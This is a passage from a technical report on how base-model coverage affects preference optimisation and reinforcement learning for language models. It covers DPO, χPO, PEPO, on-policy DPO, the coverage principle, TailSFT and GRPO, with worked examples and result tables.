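The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses. For each pair in which people preferred y⁺ to y⁻, DPO therefore minimises

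−log σ(β log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)))

The DPO loss falls when the preferred response's density ratio rises relative to the rejected response's. It uses only the responses in the dataset, so DPO takes less compute than RLHF.

### Probability can move to responses outside the data

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO and RLHF need different coverage. Some researchers had treated the two methods as equivalent because they start from the same objective.

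Suppose the base model outputs y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never outputs y₃, so the data contain no y₃. The DPO loss depends only on the density ratio of y₁ relative to that of y₂. If training multiplies both probabilities by 0.9 and moves the remaining 10 per cent to y₃, the loss does not change.

Song and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if the reward implied by the DPO policy has a small mean squared error on the base model's responses. For example, if this reward is 0.01 too low for both y₁ and y₂, the mean squared error is only 0.0001. With β = 0.1, the policy then gives each of them 9.5 per cent less probability than it should and gives the difference to y₃, which makes the KL divergence from the base model infinite.

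Real language models give every response some probability, so the infinite divergence is an artefact of the example. If the base model produced y₃ once in a billion draws, the shift would add only about 1.7 nats to the divergence. But the trained model would still return y₃ 9.5 per cent of the time, even though there is no evidence about its quality.

RLHF limits this because it samples new responses from the current model during training. If y₃ begins to appear, the KL penalty applies to it directly. The reward model scores the new responses, so they don't need human labels. Song and colleagues therefore call RLHF an online method and DPO an offline one.

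In their theorems, DPO needs global coverage, which means that no policy has a density ratio above some constant. The base model must then give every possible response at least a minimum probability. RLHF needs only local coverage, which limits the density ratios of policies within a certain KL divergence of the base model. That divergence is 2R/β if the reward model's scores lie between −R and R. In both cases, the regret is at most on the order of the relevant constant times the reward model's root-mean-square error. RLHF's guarantee is therefore never worse than DPO's and can be much better.

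The size of the improvement depends on the KL penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the divergence is 20 nats. No policy in the four-response example is more than 6.9 nats from the base model, so local coverage is the same as global coverage, and both constants are 1,000. Raising β to 1 lowers the limit to 2 nats, but the local constant falls only to 386.

Both theorems also use the density ratios of whole responses, although a neural network can generalise from one response to another. Song and colleagues simulated such generalisation with 100 responses described by 16 numerical features. They trained on 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, which didn't include the best one. DPO and online reinforcement learning both raised the probability of the best response, while the probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. In a second simulation, 500 responses were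 unrelated to one another and the data covered half of them. DPO then raised the average probability of the uncovered half, even though the data contained no information about their quality. The data therefore have to cover the features that determine quality, but not necessarily the best response itself.

### Adding samples without labels

Song and colleagues also propose Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on new, unlabelled responses from the model being trained. They tested it on TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, with two small Pythia models. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the table gives averages over three runs.

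| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The new samples kept the model closer to the base model and improved the summaries. HyPO still had a lower win rate than RLHF, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not explain all of RLHF's advantage. For instance, a separately trained reward model may generalise better.

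### χPO and the weakness of the KL penalty

A policy with a small KL divergence can still have very large density ratios, so Song and colleagues doubt that RLHF with a KL penalty can reach single-policy concentrability. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, get there with a small change to DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces the logarithm of each density ratio z in the loss with

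z + log z

It also clips the resulting difference between the two responses.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the model must imply a 90 per cent preference for one response over another, while the rejected response keeps its original probability. DPO then has to raise the preferred response to 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times its original probability, while χPO has to raise it by a factor of only about 20.

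The extra z corresponds to a chi-squared penalty, which makes χPO pessimistic in the same way as InferenceTimePessimism in the previous section. The formula still needs the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the density ratio then no longer determines the reward.

With n comparisons and |Π| policies that training could produce, Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's regret relative to any policy with coverage coefficient C is at most of the order of

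√(C × log|Π|/n)

To achieve this, the developer has to choose β according to C. A value chosen without knowing C gives a bound proportional to C instead of √C. The formula also omits a factor that grows as e^(2R), where rewards range from 0 to R. For R = 5, e^(2R) is about 22,000. This factor appears because, under the Bradley–Terry model, when one response nearly always wins, the comparisons contain little information about how much better it is.

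Huang and colleagues illustrate how χPO differs from DPO with a small problem. The dataset has 1,000 comparisons, and the base model gives one response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being drawn. One is worth 1 and the other 0, and the developer knows everything except which is which. All other responses are worth 0. About 14 per cent of datasets contain neither rare response, so the fitted reward may swap their values. If it does and β is 0.032, DPO returns the worthless rare response 99.99 per cent of the time, while χPO returns it 0.8 per cent of the time.

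In this case, DPO would do much better with a larger β. With β at about 0.15, it would return the common response 94 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues also construct a more elaborate problem on which DPO does badly for every β.

They compared the two methods on TL;DR with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates in per cent, with standard errors over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the data.

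| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

The first row is a standard setting for DPO, and the methods perform almost equally there. χPO does much better when training runs too long or β is too small. This is partly because χPO applies two penalties, so the same β restrains it more. The experiment is good evidence that χPO tolerates poor tuning, but not that it beats well-tuned DPO.

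The theory also requires consistent preferences. If people prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, no reward function can describe their choices. A natural goal is then a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage can't guarantee finding one, however large the dataset, because the data must also cover the policies that might beat it.

### Data from other models

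χPO's guarantee assumes that the compared responses came from the base model. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, object that this is often false. UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose response probabilities developers can't obtain. The density ratios in χPO's penalty then don't measure how well the data cover a response.

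Their method, PEPO, uses disagreement between models as the measure of uncertainty instead:

1. Split the comparisons into several parts.
2. Train a separate copy of the model on each part with a slightly more cautious DPO loss.
3. Give each response the lowest probability that any copy gives it, after an adjustment for each prompt, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose one copy assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to b, c and d, and another assigns 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01. Without the adjustment, PEPO returns d about 1 per cent of the time. It uses rejection sampling with one copy as the proposal, so it needs more draws for prompts on which the copies disagree.

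Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee under single-policy concentrability, but only for a finite number of prompts and responses, each treated separately in the analysis. They report consistent improvements over DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The protection requires extra computation each time a user generates a response, because several copies of the model have to evaluate it.

*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces χPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one to handle corrupted or privacy-protected labels. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) also gives guarantees under single-policy concentrability. According to the paper, some earlier pessimistic methods had similar guarantees but were impractical because they required searching a set of plausible reward functions for the worst case.

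### Which responses to compare

Collecting new comparisons can improve coverage. In on-policy DPO, the current model generates pairs of responses, people or an AI judge compare them, and DPO updates the model before the next round. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) noted in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that experiments had given conflicting results on whether such data are necessary.

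Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse how coverage changes between rounds. If the first batch is large enough, the updated model is closer to the target and covers it better, so the next batch is more informative. For a simplified class of models, they compare the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε in the model's parameters. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, it is

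- at least C/ε² for any method that uses only the base model's responses
- the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε) for on-policy DPO

Here C measures coverage of the features of responses, and R bounds the distance between the target's parameters and the base model's. If C is 10,000, R is 10 and ε is 0.1, the first formula gives a million comparisons and the second about 46,000. At ε = 1 the advantage disappears, which may be one reason experiments disagreed. The first batch has to be about as large as C, so on-policy training still needs initial coverage.

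Each round must also measure density ratios against the original base model. Kim and colleagues point out that if each round uses the previous round's model instead, the reward's effect accumulates. Ten rounds then have the same effect as one round with β divided by ten, and the model drifts towards always returning the highest-scoring response.

Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half of the comparisons from a distribution fixed in advance to minimize the largest uncertainty about any response, a method called G-optimal design. In the four-response example, if the responses share no features, the design draws each one 25 per cent of the time. The largest variance, in the units of their analysis, falls from 999 under the base model to 3. Two rounds of training are then enough in their setting, and the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on the base model's coverage.

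This design is hard to carry out for real language models. Developers have to know which features matter and obtain responses that the base model almost never gives, perhaps from another model or a human writer. The method also computes a separate distribution for every prompt, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether developers can avoid this.

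## How does next-token training produce coverage?

All the methods so far depend on how well a base model covers good responses, but developers train base models to predict the next token of existing text, not for coverage. This training minimises cross-entropy on the training examples, which means finding the model that makes them most probable (maximum likelihood).

Repeated sampling often finds long answers, even though KL divergence generally grows with response length. Under the exponential rule from earlier in the report, best-of-N would be hopeless for such answers. Chen and colleagues offer an explanation they call the coverage principle, which is that maximum likelihood, the objective in next-token training, tends to produce good coverage even when it leaves the KL divergence large.

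### Missing a rare response

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the rarer one has probability 0.001 under the data distribution. Maximum likelihood sets each response's probability to its frequency in the training data. A training set of 1,000 examples lacks the rarer response 37 per cent of the time. The model then gives that response probability zero, and the KL divergence is infinite. But the coverage profile is at most 0.001 at any threshold of 2 or more, because the model gives the other response almost exactly its true probability.

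With 10,000 examples, the rarer response appears with at least half its true frequency 97 per cent of the time, and in those cases no density ratio exceeds 2. So the model learns roughly how common a response is unless the response is so rare that missing it hardly matters. Chen and colleagues show that, for n examples, the profile is at most on the order of log(1/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

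The same thing can happen with long responses. In a second example, one kind of prompt has probability 1/(2n), so more than half of training sets don't contain it. The probabilities of all H tokens in its response depend on a single number, which can't be learned from the other prompts. If a model has the wrong number, the error repeats at every token. For any method of choosing a model from this class, some data distribution makes the KL divergence at least H/(4n) with probability at least 25 per cent. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 tokens, that is 2.5 nats. Under the exponential rule, getting within 0.1 of the data's success rate would then take about 70 billion samples. But only one in 2,000 prompts is of the unlearned kind, so failing on all of them would lower the success rate by at most 0.0005.

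### The theorem

Write π_D for the data distribution and π̂ for the maximum-likelihood model from a class Π. The theorem measures the richness of the class by 𝒩(α), the smallest number of models such that every model in Π agrees with one of them to within α on the log-probability of every response. For N of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ and ignoring constants,

Cov_N(π_D ‖ π̂) ≤ (1/log N) × min over ε of [log 𝒩(ε)/n + ε] + [log 𝒩(c log N) + log(1/δ)]/n

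where c is a small constant.

The first term reflects how hard it is to tell similar models apart. It is divided by log N, so raising the threshold N from 10 to 10,000 cuts it to a quarter. The second term accounts for responses missing from the training data. Two models count as different in this term only if they differ by more than a factor of N^c on some response, so the term depends less on the richness of the class as N grows. But it never falls below log(1/δ)/n, since no number of samples recovers a response to which the model gives zero probability.

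The division by log N comes from the logarithmic loss:

1. The class contains π_D, so the maximum-likelihood model must make the training data at least as probable as π_D does.
2. Each training example that the model under-covers by a factor of N puts it at least log N nats behind π_D.
3. The model can only catch up by giving other examples more probability than π_D does. A model chosen in advance can do this only by luck, and it gets k nats ahead of π_D with probability at most exp(−k).
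4. The number of under-covered examples times log N is therefore limited by how far ahead the luckiest model in the class can get.

The full proof counts only the part of each loss above log 4. For a class of a million models, these excesses total at most 37 nats with 99 per cent probability. The best-fitting model can then under-cover at most 11 training examples by a factor of 100, and at most four by a factor of 10,000. These bounds hold for any number of examples and any response length. The second term of the theorem comes from extending the bounds from training examples to new ones.

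KL divergence has no such guarantee because one missed response can increase it by an amount proportional to the response's length. The proof avoids this problem by counting how many examples the model under-covers by a factor of at least N, regardless of how far each one exceeds N.

Length can still matter indirectly, because the class may become richer as responses get longer. Chen and colleagues examine this for autoregressive linear models, which pick each token with a softmax over weighted sums of fixed features. When there are many features, the average profile is at most, ignoring constants,

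√(σ²/(n × log N)) + B²/n

B is an upper bound on the size of the features, and σ² is the sum over tokens of how unpredictable each token's features are given the preceding text. If B = 1 and only 20 tokens of a 1,000-token proof involve a real choice, σ² is on the order of 20. If every token is unpredictable, σ² grows with length, and in the worst case the model needs at least as many examples as a response has tokens.

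### The assumptions

The most demanding assumption is that the model class contains the data distribution exactly. Suppose the class contains only two models, 99 per cent of prompts are common and 1 per cent are rare, and every prompt has two equally likely responses. Model A splits the probability 30 to 70 on common prompts and is exact on rare ones. Model B is exact on common prompts but gives one response to each rare prompt a thousandth of its true probability. Model A has no density ratio above 1.7, whereas B under-covers 0.5 per cent of the data by a factor of 1,000. But A's KL divergence is 0.086 nats and B's is 0.031, so with enough data maximum likelihood selects B. Chen and colleagues use a similar construction to show that more data does not always fix poor coverage. They prove better guarantees for convex classes, but neural networks generally don't form one.

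By the chain rule given earlier, the data must also cover the task. The theorem assumes that the same kinds of prompts appear in training and in use. A mismatch adds a separate coverage coefficient for the prompts.

### The graph experiments

In the path-finding experiment by Chen and colleagues, KL divergence grew with length but the coverage profile did not, because the hardest graphs were rare, as the unlearned prompts above were.

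A second experiment with small models and layered graphs shows how KL can improve while coverage gets worse. Each graph had four valid paths, but the training data used only one. One rule determined that path in 90 per cent of graphs, and the opposite rule determined it in the other 10 per cent. The prompt contained enough information to tell which rule applied, but the model couldn't learn to use it during fine-tuning. The table compares two idealised models that can't tell the graphs apart and divide their probability between the two rules' paths.

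| Probability on the common and rare rule's paths | KL (nats) | Cov_4 | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.996 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.957 |

The second model has half the KL of the first and much better single-sample accuracy, but it makes the rarer rule's path only one fifth as likely. Similarly, the trained model's KL kept falling over 50,000 updates, while its profile improved at first and then worsened in the second half of training.

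Chen and colleagues compared checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and found that KL and the profile predicted pass@4 about equally well, but the profile predicted pass@8 and pass@12 better. The profile's success is somewhat expected. The data contain only one path for each graph, so a graph's density ratio is one divided by the model's chance of finding that path, and the same chance determines pass@N. The experiment is more informative about KL, because it shows that the checkpoint with the lowest KL can have worse coverage than another checkpoint.

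### Choosing checkpoints by tournament

Since developers generally can't compute the profile directly, Chen and colleagues compare checkpoints with one another on examples from the data:

1. For each pair of checkpoints, count the share of examples to which the second gives at least N times as much probability as the first.
2. Record each checkpoint's worst share against any rival.
3. Choose the checkpoint whose worst share is smallest.

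With N = 4, the second model in the table loses to the first on 10 per cent of examples, because the first gives their paths a probability of 0.5 and the second gives them 0.1, which is less than a quarter of that. The first model never loses by a factor of 4, so the tournament selects it, whereas selecting by cross-entropy would favour the second.

The guarantee holds even if no checkpoint matches the data distribution, but it compares the chosen checkpoint with the best one at different thresholds. Ignoring constants, one version for N = 100 bounds the chosen checkpoint's Cov_1,000 by the sum of the best checkpoint's Cov_10, 0.1, and a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. A more complicated tournament, which also draws samples from the checkpoints, removes the 0.1 under a stronger assumption.

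In the graph experiment, the simple tournament chose checkpoints with higher pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL. Chen and colleagues tested only this one of their proposed interventions. They support the next two only with proofs for autoregressive linear models.

### Gradient normalisation and test-time updates

The theorem describes the best-fitting model, but developers train models with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters a little after each example or batch. Chen and colleagues prove that one pass of SGD can produce poor coverage when responses are long. On some problems, at any constant learning rate, the coverage profile after T updates is at least on the order of H/(T × log N). Some prompts produce gradients that grow with response length, so they require a small learning rate, but at that rate the model learns other prompts very slowly.

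Gradient normalisation limits the size of each update. With g as the average gradient over a batch and η as the learning rate, the parameters move by

η × g/(λ + ‖g‖)

where λ is a small constant for numerical stability. The resulting bound on the average profile has no explicit dependence on length. The batches are necessary because normalising the gradient of a single example would bias the direction of learning. Chen and colleagues speculate that Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales the update to each parameter separately, has a similar benefit.

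The other proposal changes the parameters while the model writes. After sampling each token, the model takes a gradient step that makes that token more likely in its context, then samples the next. Once the response is complete, the parameters return to their original values. Combined with training that also updates after every token, this gives a slightly better bound than maximum likelihood does.

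A simpler rule of the same kind shows why it could help. Suppose the right response to an unfamiliar prompt is 100 tokens that are all "yes". A model that guesses yes or no with equal probability at each token produces this response about once in 10³⁰ responses. If the model instead sets the probability of "yes" to (number of yeses so far + 1)/(number of tokens so far + 2), it produces the right response once in 101 responses, because it can continue a pattern that it started by chance.

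### Fine-tuning larger models

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on prompts with example answers, and it can reduce pass@N on larger models. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on 12,000 MATH problems to give answers without reasoning. Pass@1 on test problems rose with each epoch, but pass@N fell for N of 256 or more.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a level of coverage for a given amount of data, not an improvement with every update. Repeated passes also add no new examples. But it means that a falling loss or rising accuracy isn't enough to show that coverage is improving.

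*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) tests OLMo-3 7B for the same problem, using pass@16 to approximate the coverage profile. It considers test problems that the base model solved in some but not all batches of 16 samples. For 11 combinations of fine-tuning data and benchmark, standard SFT lost more estimated coverage on these problems than it gained.

The TailSFT method records the loss on each example before training starts. At each update it leaves out the examples in the batch whose loss has fallen the most since then, so training concentrates on what the model still predicts poorly. Pass@16 was higher than with standard SFT in 15 of 18 combinations of data and benchmark, although some differences were within the noise. The largest gain, from 24 to 41 per cent, was on a test of predicting a program's output. In the worst case pass@16 fell by 2.7 points.

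Malladi and colleagues then trained some of the models further with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from the first section. The table shows results in per cent on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, after fine-tuning on three datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Method | pass@16 before GRPO | pass@1 before GRPO | pass@1 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode | Standard | 74.7 | 53.0 | 69.6 |
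| BigCode | TailSFT | 78.8 | 51.4 | 73.5 |
| Magicoder | Standard | 75.3 | 55.4 | 70.5 |
| Magicoder | TailSFT | 78.7 | 54.6 | 73.2 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | Standard | 81.2 | 58.3 | 74.7 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | TailSFT | 82.4 | 55.8 | 76.3 |

In each case, the model with lower single-sample accuracy before reinforcement learning had higher accuracy afterwards. Two comparisons on mathematics also favoured TailSFT. These results are the most direct support for the coverage principle on a larger language model, but they aren't independent, since four of the five authors also worked on the original theory.

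Developers can also change the loss itself. One option, which *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* introduced, is to minimise

−log(1 − (1 − π(y | x))^K)

When y is the only correct response, this loss is the negative log of pass@K. With K = 16, a response with probability 0.5 has about 1/4,000 of the influence on training that it has under the ordinary loss, while a response with probability 0.001 has almost the same influence under both. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on MATH with a loss designed for pass@64. Compared with standard SFT, pass@64 was 7.8 points higher and pass@1 was 2.3 points lower.

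Fine-tuning can even raise coverage above the base model's. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes a self-supervised method that raised pass@100 on three programming benchmarks by 7.9 to 12.3 points. Stronger settings tended to lower pass@1, but at the mildest settings the loss on two benchmarks was too small to distinguish from zero.

These language-model tests all concern fine-tuning, so they are only indirect evidence about pre-training. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) tracked supervised pre-training, but in models that control robots. Pass@k at large k fell in late checkpoints. Among checkpoints with similar pass@1, those with higher pass@k at large k did better after further training, but pass@k didn't rank all checkpoints reliably. Some much earlier checkpoints had better coverage but lower pass@1, and they overtook the later ones only with a large enough reinforcement learning budget.

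## How much coverage does reinforcement learning need to start?

If a model answers a problem correctly once in a thousand samples, best-of-N can still solve it with a few thousand samples. Reinforcement learning usually draws only a handful of samples per prompt at a time during training, and a right-or-wrong reward gives it nothing to reinforce until one of those samples is correct.

### When a group of responses gives a signal

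GRPO, the group-based algorithm from the first section, turns each response's reward into an advantage, which Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, write as

advantage = (reward − group mean)/group standard deviation

If all the responses in a group fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group gives no gradient. The same happens if they all succeed. A KL penalty still acts in such a group, but it only pulls the model back towards π_ref. With G responses, the chance of a mixed group is

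1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| p | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 8 | 0.8% | 7.7% | 57% | 99% | 57% |
| Groups of 64 | 6.2% | 47% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |

At p = 0.001, only about one in 125 groups of 8 responses is mixed. With groups of 64, this rises to about one in 16, but it still takes about 1,000 responses to get one mixed group. However, GRPO gives rare successes more weight. A single success among eight responses has an advantage of about 2.6, while each success has an advantage of 1 when half the group succeeds.

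A low success probability p matters less when there are many prompts. Suppose p is 0.001 on each of 10,000 prompts and training draws 80 responses to each. About 92 per cent of the prompts never produce a success, but the run still produces about 800 successes, and what the model learns from them may carry over to the other prompts.

Penalising wrong responses is a poor substitute for rewarding correct ones. Hu and colleagues trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on a single mathematics problem at a time. When a correct response earned 1 and a wrong one 0, the models learned to solve the problem every time, even with one response per round. When a correct response earned 0 and a wrong one −1, training was erratic and the models kept failing. This is plausible because penalising one wrong response still leaves a vast number of others the model could give.

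When p was below 0.05, the models still learned the problem, but in about 400 rounds instead of 200. Their accuracy on other problems first rose, then usually fell below the base model's. Using GRPO's advantages prevented this drop in two of five runs with a Llama model and three of five with a Qwen model. Training on a single problem is an extreme case, but it shows that learning a rare success can weaken a model's other abilities.

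### Can a better algorithm manage without coverage?

GRPO relies on chance to find successful responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether deliberate exploration could find them sooner. They count the rewards an algorithm requests separately from the responses it samples. They measure coverage by C_∞, with the best KL-regularised policy as the target.

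They study simple models of the form

π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩/β)

where φ(y) is a list of d numerical features of the response and θ gives each feature a weight. An algorithm sees a response's features only after sampling it.

The number of rewards can stay low even when the base model's coverage is poor. XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss, needs on the order of d²/ε² rewards to get within ε of the best policy, whatever the coverage. But nobody knows how to compute its updates in polynomial time, even for these simple models. Online DPO without the bonus is easy to run, but may need about C_∞ rewards.

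The number of samples is harder to reduce. In the proof, there is a single prompt with one hidden good response. An algorithm may sample from any model in the class, but it is unlikely to see the hidden response unless θ points almost exactly in the right direction, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d. The alternative is to draw about C_∞ responses from the base model. With rewards between 0 and 1, any algorithm that requests fewer rewards than one eighth of the number of possible responses needs, up to a constant, at least

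min(exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C_∞)

samples in the worst case. With β = 0.05 and d = 8,000, the first two terms are both about 22,000, so C_∞ determines the bound for any base model with a smaller coefficient.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose sample count grows only in proportion to C_∞:

1. Draw many pairs of responses from the base model. Request rewards for a pair only if its difference in features points in a direction that earlier pairs say little about.
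2. Fit θ to the observed differences in reward.
3. For a new prompt, draw one response from the base model. Draw another by rejection sampling from the policy that the fitted θ defines, but ignore the estimated reward wherever the pairs from step 1 leave it too uncertain.
4. Request rewards for both responses, add them to the data, and repeat from step 2.

The first step can search through any number of samples without requesting many rewards, because near-duplicates add no new directions. Ignoring uncertain estimates in step 3 keeps density ratios low enough for rejection sampling. Otherwise, a badly estimated θ could favour a response that the base model almost never gives.

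The resulting policy needs on the order of C_∞ samples from the base model for each response. This extra sampling helps because, as Foster and colleagues prove, an algorithm that explores only with ordinary models from the class and returns one of them cannot both request few rewards and run in polynomial time. Under a further assumption about the target, they replace C_∞ with a coefficient for individual tokens, which can be far smaller.

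### The base model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses methods closer to those developers use. A policy gradient method, such as GRPO, makes sampled responses more probable in proportion to their reward or advantage. The analysis assumes that each prompt has exactly one correct response, which is L tokens long, with V choices for each token. A margin γ measures how clearly the model's features separate the correct next token from the others.

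On prompts where the base model's success probability is at least p, a version of policy gradient reaches an expected error of ε with about

(1/p + 1/ε)/γ²

reward queries, ignoring logarithms. With ε = 0.01, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the number of queries ten times larger.

The hardest prompts matter for the error over all prompts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile Q(ε) as the value of p that separates the hardest share ε of prompts from the rest. It is the inverse of the coverage profile for a target that always answers correctly. In the earlier example, nine prompts have p = 0.5 and a tenth has p = 0.001. The relevant quantile is 0.5 for reducing the average error to 20 per cent, but 0.001 for reducing it to 5 per cent, because the tenth prompt can no longer be left out. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that in the worst case every method needs at least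 on the order of 1/(Q(ε)γ²) reward queries, even if it can try the same prompt repeatedly.

The barrier comes from combining this result with a limit on pre-training. A base model trained on n correct examples can reach an error of about 1/(γ²n). For some tasks, no method of training on those examples beats uniform guessing on the remaining share of prompts. Reducing the error much further with right-or-wrong rewards then takes on the order of V^L queries, or 10²⁰ for 20 tokens with ten choices each.

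Process rewards, which judge a response while it is still incomplete, can reduce the number of samples needed. If a checker confirms after each token whether the response is correct so far, an algorithm can try tokens until one passes and then move to the next position. The example has 20 tokens with ten choices each, so it needs at most 200 checks. In general, the number of checks grows at worst with L × V, where L is the response length and V is the vocabulary size. A good base model needs fewer. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, it finds the correct response with about 40 checks on average, compared with about a million samples without process rewards.

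This is a strong assumption, because a perfect checker for every token provides nearly as much information as a written solution. Real problems have many valid solutions, and judges of intermediate steps make mistakes. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn accurate process rewards efficiently.

They illustrate the barrier with a small model and responses of 128 tokens. On 4 of 32 kinds of prompt, the base model's success probability was below 10⁻¹². After 4,000 updates with right-or-wrong rewards, the success probability on all four was still near zero, while process rewards raised their average. The run drew about half a million responses to those prompts, so if the success probability stayed at its initial level, the chance of even one success was below one in a million.

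They also compared Qwen3-8B-Base with the post-trained Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems. Both models had a likelihood quantile of zero for the hardest problems, which they interpret as a sign of the same barrier. But they drew only 64 responses per problem, and a model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each draw would fail all 64 draws 53 per cent of the time.

### Raising and lowering p on purpose

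Comparing different base models can't isolate the effect of p, because the models differ in other ways too. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, therefore changed p directly. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on film lines, 20 per cent of which were one particular quotation, and trained another copy to avoid that quotation. Then they applied reinforcement learning with a reward for producing the quotation. The table gives the quotation's probability before and after reinforcement learning, in per cent, from 10,000 samples.

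| Model | Raised: before | Raised: after | Unmodified: before | Unmodified: after | Suppressed: before | Suppressed: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 | 100.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75 | 99.6 | 3.52 | 99.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04 | 98.7 | 0.48 | 10.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96 | 92.5 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every model that started with coverage above 3 per cent learned the quotation, and none that started at zero did. The largest unmodified model failed while a smaller one succeeded, so size didn't make up for missing coverage. Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps, then improved rapidly.

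Clay and colleagues say the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely, but in their table its probability rose about twentyfold. With groups of 8, a p of 0.48 per cent would give a mixed group 4 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for Qwen2-7B's 3.52 per cent. Longer training might have been enough. The results don't establish a fixed threshold for p, because the p a run needs depends on how many responses it draws.

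### Starting from early checkpoints

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest point at which reinforcement learning works. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics data, and applied GRPO to checkpoints from throughout the run. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, GRPO raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) from about 2 to about 18 per cent. From 10 billion tokens on, GRPO alone matched the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

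Those early results are less reliable than they look because the reported figures leave out runs that failed to improve. These failures occurred with certain random seeds at some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, so a run's success near the limit seems to depend partly on luck.

Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. Measuring pass@k therefore takes little compute and helps test whether a checkpoint is ready, although part of the relationship exists because models that were better before training remained better after it. Drawing more responses per prompt didn't change the final result.

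### Ways to raise p

Developers can raise the chance of a success before reinforcement learning starts, or change the task or reward so that the first useful signal comes sooner.

| Method | What it changes | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | The model first learns from complete solutions | Solutions to similar problems |
| Mid-training | The model first reads more relevant text | A large amount of suitable text |
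| Hints or partial solutions | The model only has to finish a solution | Correct solutions to the training problems |
| Curricula | Training starts with problems the model sometimes solves | Problems of graded difficulty |
| Denser rewards | Partial progress earns credit | A reliable judge of partial progress |
| Exploration bonuses | Informative or unusual responses earn extra reward | A usable measure of uncertainty or novelty |

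The evidence is clearest for **supervised examples**. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit, modulo 10. The models could perform each operation almost perfectly but had never combined them. Qu then gave them 0, 100 or 300 examples of combined operations before GRPO. The table shows pass@1 (%) on new combinations, with the results after GRPO averaged over three runs.

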